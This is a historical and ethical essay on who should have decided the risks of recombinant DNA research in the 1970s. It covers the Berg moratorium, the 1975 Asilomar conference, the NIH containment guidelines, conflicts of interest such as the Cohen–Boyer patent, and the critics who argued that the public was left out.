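# Who should have decided the risks of recombinant DNA: the scientists at Asilomar or the public in Cambridge, Massachusetts

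## The experiments, the feared hazard and the order of events

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, and they usually copy it inside a bacterium. Researchers in California developed the method in the early 1970s. By July 1974 some of them were asking colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the new organisms would be dangerous.

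In February 1975 about 140 invited professionals, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed on terms for resuming recombinant DNA experiments. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the same experiments at Harvard and MIT, asked a board of residents for advice, and made that advice law early the next year. People still argue about which group had the right to decide, and the argument is hard to follow without knowing what the biologists were doing.

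### Cutting, joining and copying a gene

DNA is shaped like a long twisted ladder. Its rungs are made of four chemical bases, whose order determines which proteins a cell builds. A gene is a stretch of DNA that codes for one protein. Most of a bacterium's genes sit on its chromosome, but many bacteria also carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that replicate separately and can sometimes pass from one bacterium to another.

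The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the work, described the procedure in a draft environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). A researcher extracts DNA from two sorts of cell, one that has the gene she wants and one that has a plasmid. She adds a restriction enzyme, a bacterial protein that cuts DNA at particular points. The enzyme opens the plasmid's ring and cuts the other DNA into fragments. With a suitable enzyme, the cut ends all have matching "sticky" tails, so fragments attach to opened plasmids when she mixes the two. Another enzyme, DNA ligase, seals the joins. The plasmid is now a vector, a carrier for the foreign fragment. She puts it into a host cell, usually the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which copies the ring as it grows and divides. Finally, she picks out a cell with the right fragment and lets it multiply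 into a clone, a population of identical cells that all carry the fragment.

Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* how sticky ends made pieces of DNA easy to join. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and her colleague Ronald Davis showed that an enzyme called EcoRI left such ends on any DNA it cut. In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer and the geneticist Stanley Cohen used EcoRI to join bacterial plasmids and grew the joined plasmids in *E. coli*. By October, working with another Stanford student, John Morrow, they had done the same with frog DNA.

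The bacteria transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the intermediate step in making a protein. In 1976, NIH reported that accurate expression of such genes had mostly not yet been demonstrated, so it was still unclear whether bacteria could make working animal proteins. If they could, they might produce human insulin cheaply, but they might also produce something harmful inside a person.

### Berg's SV40 experiment

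The first alarm came before any of these successes. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was studying simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His postdoctoral fellow David Jackson was joining SV40 DNA to a plasmid containing *E. coli* genes, to find out whether bacterial genes would work in mammalian cells. Mertz planned to put the joined molecule into *E. coli* instead, so that she could copy the virus's genes and study how they cause tumours.

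In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. SV40 was known to transform cultured human cells so that they looked like tumour cells, and Mertz meant to put its genes into what Pollack called "a bug that grows in your gut". Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, a history by the director of NIH when it wrote its rules, quotes Pollack comparing the situation to the time before Hiroshima.

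Berg at first saw no real danger. He consulted other scientists, including virologists at NIH, and then shelved the experiment. Fredrickson dates this decision to the autumn of 1971 and Yi to the winter. Jackson had made the hybrid DNA by then, but nobody in the laboratory tried to put it into a bacterium. Mertz made more of it in 1972 by the quicker EcoRI method. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried it in *E. coli*, she said that she had sterilised it in an autoclave because of the possible hazard.

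Some evidence about SV40 in humans already existed because the virus had accidentally contaminated early polio vaccine, which millions of people received. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers of the 1975 conference, reported in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that there was no indication they had suffered any related difficulty. She did not treat this as proof of safety, since researchers had also isolated SV40 and related viruses from people with several diseases. Exposure to the virus in a vaccine is also little evidence about the effects of a gut bacterium that carries viral genes and keeps dividing.

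### Why a gut bacterium caused concern

*E. coli* was the obvious host because biologists knew it better than any other organism. The laboratory strain, K-12, came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had lived in culture ever since. It does not usually settle in the human bowel, even in large doses, which was the main argument for using it.

K-12 does survive passage through the bowel, however, and the worry was that on the way it might pass its plasmid to bacteria that live in the gut permanently, which could then multiply and spread from person to person. Accidental swallowing was easy to imagine in the laboratories Fredrickson describes, where people drew up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes and centrifuges gave off a mist of *E. coli*. The plasmids that researchers chose as vectors could not promote their own transfer, so a K-12 cell would first have to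 pick up a second plasmid that could. Singer wrote that such two-step transfers were usually undetectable in tests designed to resemble natural conditions. She also passed on the advice that people taking antibiotics, or with certain digestive disorders, should stay away from the work until they recovered.

Even a bacterium that received the plasmid would probably do badly, since useless foreign genes tend to slow growth. In an example from NIH, altered bacteria start as 90 per cent of a population but grow 10 per cent more slowly than their natural rivals. After 207 generations, or roughly eight days at one hour per generation, they make up one in a million of the population.

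That reasoning fails when the new gene helps the bacterium. Antibiotic resistance is the clearest case, because resistant bacteria outgrow the rest wherever people or farm animals take the drug. Resistance genes had already spread between species in this way outside the laboratory, so the fear of new resistant strains was based on something doctors had observed for twenty years.

Toxins were the next worry. Bacteria seemed able to use genes from other bacterial species, so a harmless strain that received a toxin gene might start making the toxin. More would have to go wrong for tumour virus genes to cause harm. They would have to work in a bacterium, or get out of it and into human cells, and hardly any data existed on either. Researchers also worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which they cut up all of an animal's DNA and cloned the pieces without knowing what was on them, because a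 piece might contain a dormant virus.

All of this was conjecture, and NIH was frank about it: there was "no known instance" of a dangerous organism produced by the technique.

### Physical and biological containment

The scientists at Asilomar, and then NIH, relied on containment to limit the risk. Physical containment uses rooms, equipment and working habits to keep organisms from escaping. Biological containment uses a host or vector so weak that it is unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH Guidelines of June 1976 set four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three biological levels, EK1 to EK3, and assigned most *E. coli* experiments one of each.

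P1 was an ordinary laboratory, where staff worked on open benches with standard microbiological technique and the public could come in. A P2 laboratory was similar but needed an autoclave somewhere in the building. Staff limited access during experiments and used a safety cabinet for any work likely to produce a lot of spray. Controlled corridors, air locks or double doors separated a P3 laboratory from public areas. Air flowed inward from the corridor, and nobody handled an open vessel outside a cabinet. A P4 laboratory occupied a separate building or a completely isolated zone, of the kind designed for organisms that cause serious epidemics. It had sealed walls, floors and ceilings, air locks for supplies, and rooms where staff changed clothes and showered on the way in and out. The air pressure was lower inside than outside, and the facility treated exhaust air and liquid waste before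 releasing them.

EK1 was the existing K-12 strain with vectors that do not spread easily. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacterium or the vector further, for example by making it dependent on unusual nutrients or sensitive to bile salts. They then had to show in laboratory tests that a marker gene on the vector survived under natural conditions no more than once per 100 million bacteria. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or primates. By January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

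Under the 1976 rules, a shotgun experiment with bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. One with DNA from adult primates, including humans, needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. No EK3 system existed, so only the few P4 laboratories could do it. The same rule covered DNA from animal viruses. Since SV40 counted as a low-risk tumour virus, Mertz's 1971 experiment would have been allowed, but only in a P4 laboratory and with a crippled strain.

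The Guidelines prohibited some experiments. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, clone genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or release recombinant organisms into the environment. They also could not give a microbe a drug resistance that it was not known to acquire naturally if doing so might compromise the drug's use against disease. NIH (1976) announced that the Guidelines bound its own laboratories and the researchers it funded, and that the penalty for breaking them was loss of funding. The Guidelines did not bind private companies.

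### From a telephone call to an ordinance

For two years after Pollack's call, the discussion stayed almost entirely among molecular biologists. It widened in June 1973, when Boyer described the plasmid work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting in New Hampshire. (NIH's chronology puts the meeting in July, but the later histories agree on June.) Two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. The Academy turned to Berg, and his committee's letter of July 1974 asked for the moratorium, a voluntary pause on two types of experiment. The first type gave bacteria new resistance or toxins, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses.

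| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June 1971 | Pollack telephones Berg to object to the SV40 experiment |
| 22–24 January 1973 | First Asilomar meeting: about 100 scientists discuss the hazards of tumour viruses |
| June 1973 | Gordon Conference votes to send a letter of concern; *Science* prints it in September |
| July 1974 | Berg letter asks for the moratorium and an international meeting |
| 24–27 February 1975 | Asilomar conference ends the moratorium, with containment rules |
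| 23 June 1976 | NIH issues its Guidelines |
| July 1976 | After public hearings, Cambridge pauses higher-containment experiments |
| August 1976 | Cambridge appoints a review board of residents |
| February 1977 | Cambridge passes its ordinance |

### Three questions that people run together

The size of the hazard was a question of fact, though nobody knew the answer in 1975. It depended on whether plasmids pass from K-12 to gut bacteria often enough to matter. The committee that drafted the Guidelines admitted that for the time being the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", and Fredrickson points out that the experiments that might have settled the matter were among those under restriction. Later evidence lowered most estimates of the hazard.

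Biology alone cannot settle whether the hazard was worth accepting, because that also depends on how much the benefits matter, who gets them and who runs the risk. NIH thought laboratory workers were the most exposed, while the people who stood to gain included patients who needed insulin or clotting factor. At the 1973 meeting Francis Black of Yale argued for accepting some risk in the search for a cure for cancer. Yi quotes him saying that even the deaths of five or ten people "might be a small price" for the lives saved, a judgment someone could find monstrous without disputing his numbers.

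Berg and Mertz, who worked in his laboratory, had given up the same experiment but disagreed about who was entitled to make that decision. At the same meeting, Berg said that to do less than define the hazards would be to play Russian roulette with the welfare of people "who depend on our judgment for their own safety". He was urging caution, and he assumed that scientists would exercise it. Mertz, looking back in 1977, thought it was for society to decide whether a discovery was to its benefit, "not for us, as scientists, to decide".

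The containment levels show how easily the first two questions merge. A microbiologist can measure whether a strain survives less than once in 100 million. Deciding that this is rare enough is a judgement about acceptable risk, though the rules make it look like a measurement. Sometimes the committee had to vote. In April 1976 it split eight to four over whether DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs, could go into the less crippled EK1 hosts. Fredrickson, as director, adopted the majority's view.

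Who was entitled to decide depends partly on the size of the hazard. If the experiments had been known to be harmless, people outside the laboratory would have had little reason to ask for a say. But when the decisions had to be made, nobody knew whether the experiments were harmless.

Standing is a person's or group's rightful claim to take part in a decision, though lawyers use the word more narrowly for the right to bring a case to court. A technician who handles the cultures clearly has standing, and so, arguably, does a family living across the street from the laboratory. A decision has legitimacy if even those who disagree with it have good reason to accept it. A voter who thinks the wrong candidate won usually still accepts the result because she accepts how it came about. A legitimate decision can still be mistaken, since a city council with every right to decide might get the biology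 wrong. A panel of experts might also get the biology right without having the right to decide for the neighbours.

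## The case for the scientists deciding

Defenders of the Asilomar scientists cite their conduct as well as their expertise. They point out that the scientists raised the alarm about their own experiments, stopped doing the ones that worried them, argued about the danger in front of reporters and then passed the matter to a government agency. The strength of this defence depends on the details of what the scientists did, some of which support it more than others.

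### The letters of 1973 and 1974

The participants in the Gordon Conference left it to their co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Yale's Dieter Söll, to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) told the Academy's president, Philip Handler, that biologists could now join the DNA of bacteria and animal viruses, and that some of the products were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if these seemed necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop work.

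Handler passed the letter to a division of the Academy, whose executive committee asked Singer who should lead a study. She suggested Berg. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the Academy "bounced the problem right back" to the molecular biologists. Berg chose six colleagues, and they met for a day at MIT in April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, some for the kind of tumour virus experiment Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked". He also recalled Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

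The committee had no plasmid specialist. Stanley Cohen had reportedly asked to join, and Berg had turned him down. When Cohen found out who had met, he threatened to write his own letter, so Berg invited him to sign the committee's. Boyer and two more Stanford scientists also signed, bringing the number of signers to eleven.

In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. Type 1 covered new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or a toxin that their strain did not already have, and new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination existed in nature. Type 2 covered joining any DNA from a tumour virus or other animal virus to a plasmid or to other viral DNA.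 The signatories did not ask for a halt to experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but they asked colleagues to weigh these carefully because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

They also asked the director of NIH to appoint a committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early in 1975. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might have to wait or never happen.

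The pause was to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The signatories did not say who would judge when that had happened.

### Who came to Asilomar

Berg asked around for names but, Fredrickson reports, made the final list of invitations himself. The other organisers were Singer, David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard Medical School and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues told the Academy in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they had limited attendance to get "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". They invited people whom the session chairs had picked, people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments, and experts who could help to assess the hazards. They counted 155 participants: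 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference.

Three working groups prepared drafts. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, produced a long document that sorted experiments into many classes. Donald Brown's covered the DNA of animals and other higher organisms. Aaron Shatkin's, on animal viruses, had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its two pages on the Sunday night before the conference opened. Most of that group thought the work could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign and wrote his own minority report arguing that nobody should put animal virus DNA into bacteria until safer vectors existed. Within a day the group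 issued a new, unanimous version that endorsed biological as well as physical containment. This counts in favour of the process, because one cautious member could change the recommendation on the experiments people feared most.

The larger sessions were more contentious. James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick and signed the Berg letter, called for ending the moratorium without imposing the categories of restriction that Novick's group wanted. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Brenner asked whether anyone in the audience believed the work could go on "with absolutely no hazard".

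That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment. Other people had thought of it before, but he made the conference take it seriously. A sealed room protects the neighbours only as long as everyone inside follows the procedures, but a weakened bacterium should die even if a technician carries it out on her sleeve. People who disagreed about the danger could also work on the idea together. A group of specialists in lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, worked late that night and had designed a safer vector on paper by morning.

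### Matching containment to risk

The organisers published the results in June 1975 as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its central rule was that the effectiveness of the containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". The participants could accept this rule without agreeing on how large the risk was. Few of them, if any, thought it was zero, and they agreed that protection should be strictest at the start and that experiments should move up or down the scale as evidence came in. The four levels of containment they set out correspond roughly to what NIH later called P1 to P4.

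| Level | Experiments assigned to it | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Existing ones |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates and simpler organisms | Existing ones for bacterial DNA; the safest available for the rest |
| Moderate | Most work with animal viruses; uncharacterised DNA from birds and mammals | Weakened, with little capacity to grow outside the laboratory |
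| Moderate or high, depending on the organism | Genes that might make a bacterium more dangerous; new antibiotic resistance in established human pathogens | Weakened, and rigorously tested at the high level |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous pathogens; toxin genes; cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products | None good enough yet |

Some of the work that the Berg letter had paused therefore stayed paused. Toxin genes remained off limits, and most experiments with animal viruses could resume only in weakened hosts, which biologists were still building. On this scale, Janet Mertz's 1971 plan to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened strain. The scientists' terms were cautious, but a government agency, the NIH, still thought them too loose in places, and its Guidelines effectively restricted Mertz's experiment to P4.

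The organisers conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They also made individual researchers responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed more containment than the table suggested, telling their staff about the hazards before starting, and training them for accidents.

### The lawyers and the last morning

Dworkin (1978), one of four lawyers who attended, gives the most useful account of how the conference ended. *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* describes three days of slides and technical questions. Whenever someone raised public policy, the chairs postponed the discussion until Wednesday night, but the idea that scientists had to avoid outside control kept coming up.

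On Wednesday night Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, spoke about the social responsibility of scientists. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised the participants for avoiding the questions they had come to settle. Then Roger Dworkin explained that they might be liable if their work hurt anyone. He went through negligence, workers' compensation and federal workplace safety law. This was elementary to a lawyer, but he saw that his audience found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to keep others from doing it. Several people who drafted the conference statement that night told him the next day that the session had a major effect on it.

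This weakens the picture of scientists who chose caution purely out of concern for the public, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Liability law exists partly to make people who create a risk consider those who bear it, and on that Wednesday it did roughly that for laboratory workers and neighbours who had no part in the meeting.

The organisers handed out a provisional statement of about 2,500 words at 8.30 on Thursday morning, and the meeting had to end by noon. Berg hoped to avoid a series of ballots, but Brenner forced a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone approved. People then proposed amendments so fast that Dworkin could hardly write them down, and when they asked for more time, the chair reminded them of the deadline. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, complained that the organisers were "railroading"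 the group. Cohen objected that he could not support a statement whose wording he had not seen.

One observer counted about four hands against on the final question, but Fredrickson's sources name five people: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Lederberg and Watson had both argued during the week against rules they thought too rigid. Biologists who wanted the moratorium to continue had sent an open letter and stayed away, so their opposition was not counted in the vote. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory for gut infections, voted yes and later explained that he had not had time to consider all the issues and wanted to leave the matter open.

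Afterwards the organisers redrafted the text to reflect the votes and written comments. Berg and colleagues described the acceptance of the recommendations as "nearly unanimous". That seems fair for the principle that most work should resume with safeguards, but it is harder to believe about the details, which many participants had seen for only a few hours.

### How well the defence holds up

The scientists saw the hazard first, and they told everyone. This is the best part of the case.

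Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists and governments had acted mainly "to protect laboratory personnel, the general public, and the environment". The scientists volunteered the information. Dworkin was scathing about the conference's procedure but thought that the organisers had done nothing morally wrong. They had paused their own work, alerted the public, invited their opponents and risked the anger of their colleagues, and he found it hard to believe that any of them had benefited. He thought that blaming six scientists for failing to involve the general public meant blaming them for lacking a wisdom that nobody else had ever had.

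Defenders also say that the scientists acted against their own interest. In the short run they did, since they gave up months in a competitive field. In a March 1977 interview recounted in Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, Berg told the journalist Jim Lehrer that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", and added that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again. Over a longer period, it is less clear that the scientists acted against their interest. Berg and Singer count among the gains that "restrictive national legislation was avoided" and that scientists benefited from their prudence. Researchers may think a pause well worthwhile if it keeps legislators away.

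Not all the scientists wanted to keep the law out. In a letter written after the NIH Guidelines appeared, Singer argued for federal legislation to extend the rules to all recombinant DNA work in the United States, whoever paid for it. She also wanted to prevent differing state and local rules.

The claim that only molecular biologists could estimate the hazard is weaker. They knew best how to make the molecules, but whether a bacterium carrying them would survive in a sewer, colonise a bowel or start an epidemic was a question for people who studied infections. At the conference Anderson asked the members of Novick's panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Berg had invited some people with the right background, including Anderson,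 but they were a small minority of those who voted. The organisers acknowledged in the *Summary Statement* that molecular biologists do not generally study how bacteria survive in nature and would need to work with people who do. Still, the scientists at Asilomar probably knew more than any other group that had looked at the question by February 1975.

Baltimore told the participants on the first morning that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Dworkin argues more generally that legislatures and courts learn of a scientific development only after it has happened, and that they cannot control what goes on in other countries. The Academy's decision to hand the problem back to Berg supports his argument. No public body was ready when the scientists called for the pause, but governments moved fairly quickly after the Berg letter appeared, and several bodies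 were at work by the time the scientists ended the pause. The French research agency set up two committees, one on ethics and one on safety. NIH created its own advisory committee in October 1974, and a British working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before Asilomar.

The conference was open by the standards of scientific meetings. Reporters attended all of it and could use tape recorders, but they had to agree not to file stories until it ended. The organisers published their conclusions in the main journals but decided not to publish the proceedings, and they proposed that the Academy keep the audio tapes and forbid copying. Outsiders could learn what the scientists had decided and read good accounts of the argument, but they could not follow it while they might still have influenced the outcome.

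Finally, the scientists handed the matter to NIH. The agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The rules now had the authority of a public agency whose director answered to elected officials, but eleven of the committee's thirteen original members had been at Asilomar.

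### Whether scientists kept the moratorium

Berg and Singer wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same phrase, and Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also reports that everyone adhered to it. These should probably not count as three independent accounts, since the later writers may be relying on participants like Berg and Singer. No source reports a violation, but nobody inspected the laboratories.

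Some more direct evidence comes from Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama. In August 1974 he sent the signatories a sixteen-page memorandum and sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. He pledged to stop the Type 1 experiments he had already begun and not to start any of Type 2, although he did not accept the full scope of the recommendations. That summer France's research agency imposed a similar pause through its review of grants, so French compliance was not purely voluntary.

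A common explanation for why scientists complied is that the field was small and depended on one main funder, so nobody could risk defecting. Grace lists the field's size and the cooperation of funding bodies among the factors that seem to have mattered. NIH supported a large share of the American work and some of the leading European laboratories, and scientists who reviewed one another's grant applications would have remembered who broke ranks. But the National Science Foundation also paid for research in the United States, and the Medical Research Council supported most of the British laboratories.

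A smaller episode suggests that the funder's influence had limits. In the early 1970s NIH agreed to share Lewis's hybrid viruses, which combined SV40 with a virus that causes respiratory infections, only with researchers who signed a promise about the hazards and precautions. Some of them broke the promise, even though they all worked in the same small research community.

The difference may be that a researcher can ignore a precaution without anyone finding out, whereas a forbidden plasmid would do little for her career until she published it and revealed the violation. The moratorium was also easier to keep than an open-ended one, because it lasted only about seven months and a conference was already planned for the end of it. It is good evidence that a small group of academics who want credit for their discoveries can hold off for a limited time, but much weaker evidence about people who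 can profit from work they keep secret.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016), a history of the first NIH Guidelines, gives the most favourable verdict on what followed. It argues that four decades of successful self-regulation in recombinant DNA research show that scientists can regulate themselves, despite recent failures that seem to suggest otherwise, including accidents in 2014 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It credits this success to the researchers' willingness to pause exciting experiments, their concern for public health and their openness to other disciplines, the media and the public.

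Their example does not quite fit self-regulation in the strict sense, because although scientists wrote most of the rules, NIH issued them and backed them with the threat of lost funding. Baskin and colleagues also describe the openness of the 1970s as "thus far never replicated", which is a reason to doubt that other fields could repeat the success. One of the four lawyers recalls in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that he brought many of the conference's leaders back to Asilomar twenty-five years later, and that they agreed it had succeeded only because the organisers had deliberately narrowed the questions.

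### Stopping and starting again

The scientists knew of a possible danger that other people had not heard of, and they were the ones creating it. I think they therefore had a duty to warn others and to hold off while nobody could tell how serious the danger was, and they needed no permission to do either. A pause can do harm by delaying a treatment that someone needs, but no scientist owes the public a particular experiment on a particular date, and the Berg letter only asked colleagues to join the pause. This part of the defenders' case seems to me as strong as any argument in the controversy.

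Resuming the research is different from pausing it, because resuming exposes people who had no part in the decision. A duty to pause does not establish a right to resume, so a defender of the scientists needs another premise, and there are two likely candidates.

One argument for letting the scientists decide is that no statute had forbidden the experiments before July 1974, so scientists who had voluntarily stopped them could resume. The containment rules also made everyone safer than if Berg had kept quiet. This is a reasonable point about the law, but it is weaker as a moral argument, because the signatories of Berg's letter had announced that they could not predict what the new organisms would do. Someone who knowingly exposes others to such a risk owes them more of an explanation than someone who has never thought about it.

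The other premise is that the conference only gave advice, and that NIH supplied the authority by adopting it. Some participants saw it this way at the time. Harold Green, the lawyer who spoke on the first day, told them that government would ultimately decide the policy, and Brenner insisted that they had not come to settle "what's to be done in America next week". On this view Asilomar needed much less legitimacy of its own, and the question is whether a research agency could accept the risk on behalf of people who lived near the laboratories it funded. But the premise does not cover countries where no national body had yet issued rules. The organisers urged individual scientists there to use the conference's proposals as a guide, so a biologist who resumed work in the spring of 1975 had only her colleagues' agreement to rely on.

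## The case that Asilomar left out the people at risk

Nobody asked the laboratories' technicians, cleaners or neighbours whether the experiments should resume. Critics of Asilomar considered this the conference's main fault, and the earliest of them told the participants so before the final vote.

### The objections, from 1975 to 1977

Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, had written an *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, and participants received copies on the third morning. The letter's nine signers were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene, so the participants could not easily dismiss the signers as uninformed. In a passage Fredrickson quotes, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote that they did not believe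 molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a real part in the decision.

The conference never formally discussed the letter. Sydney Brenner recalled that "most people just read and threw away" what the group had sent (Cobb 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

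Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, made the best-known complaint that spring in a May 1975 speech at the Harvard School of Public Health. He called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate. He said that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, although the issues went far beyond their technical competence. "They were making public policy," he said. "And they were making it in private."

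Kennedy's phrase "in private" is a little unfair, since reporters sat through the whole conference. He was also late. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the critics, he began holding hearings in April 1975, nine months after the Berg letter. Congress could have stepped in while the pause lasted. But his main point still holds, because reporters could only watch, and Congress's slowness did not give the scientists its authority.

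Erwin Chargaff, a Columbia University biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Crick work out its structure, was much ruder. In a 1975 essay he wrote that Asilomar was probably the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". In a letter to *Science* in June 1976 he argued that biologists were treating an ethical problem as one of public health. He thought the main question was whether they had the right to put "an additional fearful load on generations that are not yet born". He added that people can stop splitting atoms but cannot recall a new form of life.

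Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, had taken a cautious line at Asilomar. By the autumn of 1975 he was worried about something the containment rules did not address. Bacteria and higher organisms had evolved separately for a very long time, and he thought a barrier to gene exchange between them might matter in ways nobody understood. He wanted the work confined to a few maximum-security laboratories. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard Medical School, replied that gut bacteria had been exposed to DNA from dying human cells for millions of years, so such combinations had probably already occurred and had not prospered. Davis's argument was good, but at that time it was an inference, as Sinsheimer's was.

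Zimmerman (1976), a staff scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, complained in October of that year that the NIH Guidelines did not address the larger ecological and evolutionary hazards. He also thought they left out what other parts of society might do with a technique that scientists had developed to solve their own problems.

Science for the People developed its letter into a general critique. In *Gene Implantation* (1976), its Genetics and Social Policy Group asked why the experimenters could act as "prosecutor, judge, and jury" if the experiments were on trial. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) added that certain rewards might make a researcher optimistic: publications, appointments, the esteem of colleagues, and eventually entry into business and government.

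These writers charged that the people who decided had a stake in the answer, that the people exposed to the risks had no say, that the organisers kept important subjects off the agenda, and that they passed off a political choice as a technical one. A defender of Asilomar could accept some of these charges and reject others, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### The gene-cloning patent

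The patent application on gene cloning is the standard example of a conflict of interest. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology licensing office, learned from a newspaper report that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had moved animal genes into bacteria. He persuaded a reluctant Cohen that Stanford should apply for a patent on the method. In July both inventors signed the Berg letter. Stanford filed the application on 4 November 1974, just within the one year that American law allowed for filing after publication.

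Less than four months later both men gave talks at Asilomar, and Cohen sat on Richard Novick's working group, which drafted the proposed rules for plasmid experiments. The published *Summary Statement* does not mention the application. The Patent Office granted the first patent in December 1980, and licences eventually earned Stanford and the University of California roughly a quarter of a billion dollars.

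Telling the story in that order makes it look worse than it probably was. Neither man organised the conference. The Berg letter delayed the kind of plasmid experiment on which the two had built their reputations, and Cohen voted against the final statement. In 1974 nobody had shown that a bacterium could make a useful human protein, so it was far from obvious that the patent would make a fortune. Paul Berg and other scientists objected when they learned of the patent application, but there is no good evidence that the patent changed any recommendation.

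Still, it is reasonable to expect people who set rules for a technique to tell one another that they have applied to patent it. Other commercial connections were visible in the list of participants, which included scientists from Merck, General Electric, G.D. Searle and the Italian drug firm Lepetit. Aaron Shatkin, who chaired the working group on animal viruses, came from the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, which the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche funded. Park and Thacher reported that by 1977 General Electric held three patents in the area, an official at the Commerce Department had proposed speeding up patents on the technique, and some advisers to NIH's guidelines panel had direct commercial interests in it.

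Professional stakes probably mattered more than money in 1975. Cohen had threatened to write his own letter in 1974 because, as Fredrickson records, he feared that the Berg committee's proposals might single out his field. At the conference, specialists suspected that strangers would restrict their area of research and leave others alone. Some researchers also had an interest in keeping outsiders away altogether. Park and Thacher quote Sidney Udenfriend, the director of the Roche Institute and a member of NIH's advisory committee, warning in 1976 of "brush fires" if communities became involved in decisions about biohazards.

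Asilomar's defenders usually argue that everyone who understood the method had a stake in it, so a panel without interests would have lacked the necessary knowledge. This is largely true of the molecular biology, but it only shows that the experts had to be heard, as courts hear expert witnesses without giving them a vote on the verdict.

### The people who would have been infected

James Watson had stated the problem two years earlier, at the first Asilomar meeting in January 1973. He told Francis Black that he could not accept five or ten deaths as easily as Black did, because the dead might be people with no connection to the experiments and certainly no share in "the recognition and fame" that would follow a discovery about cancer.

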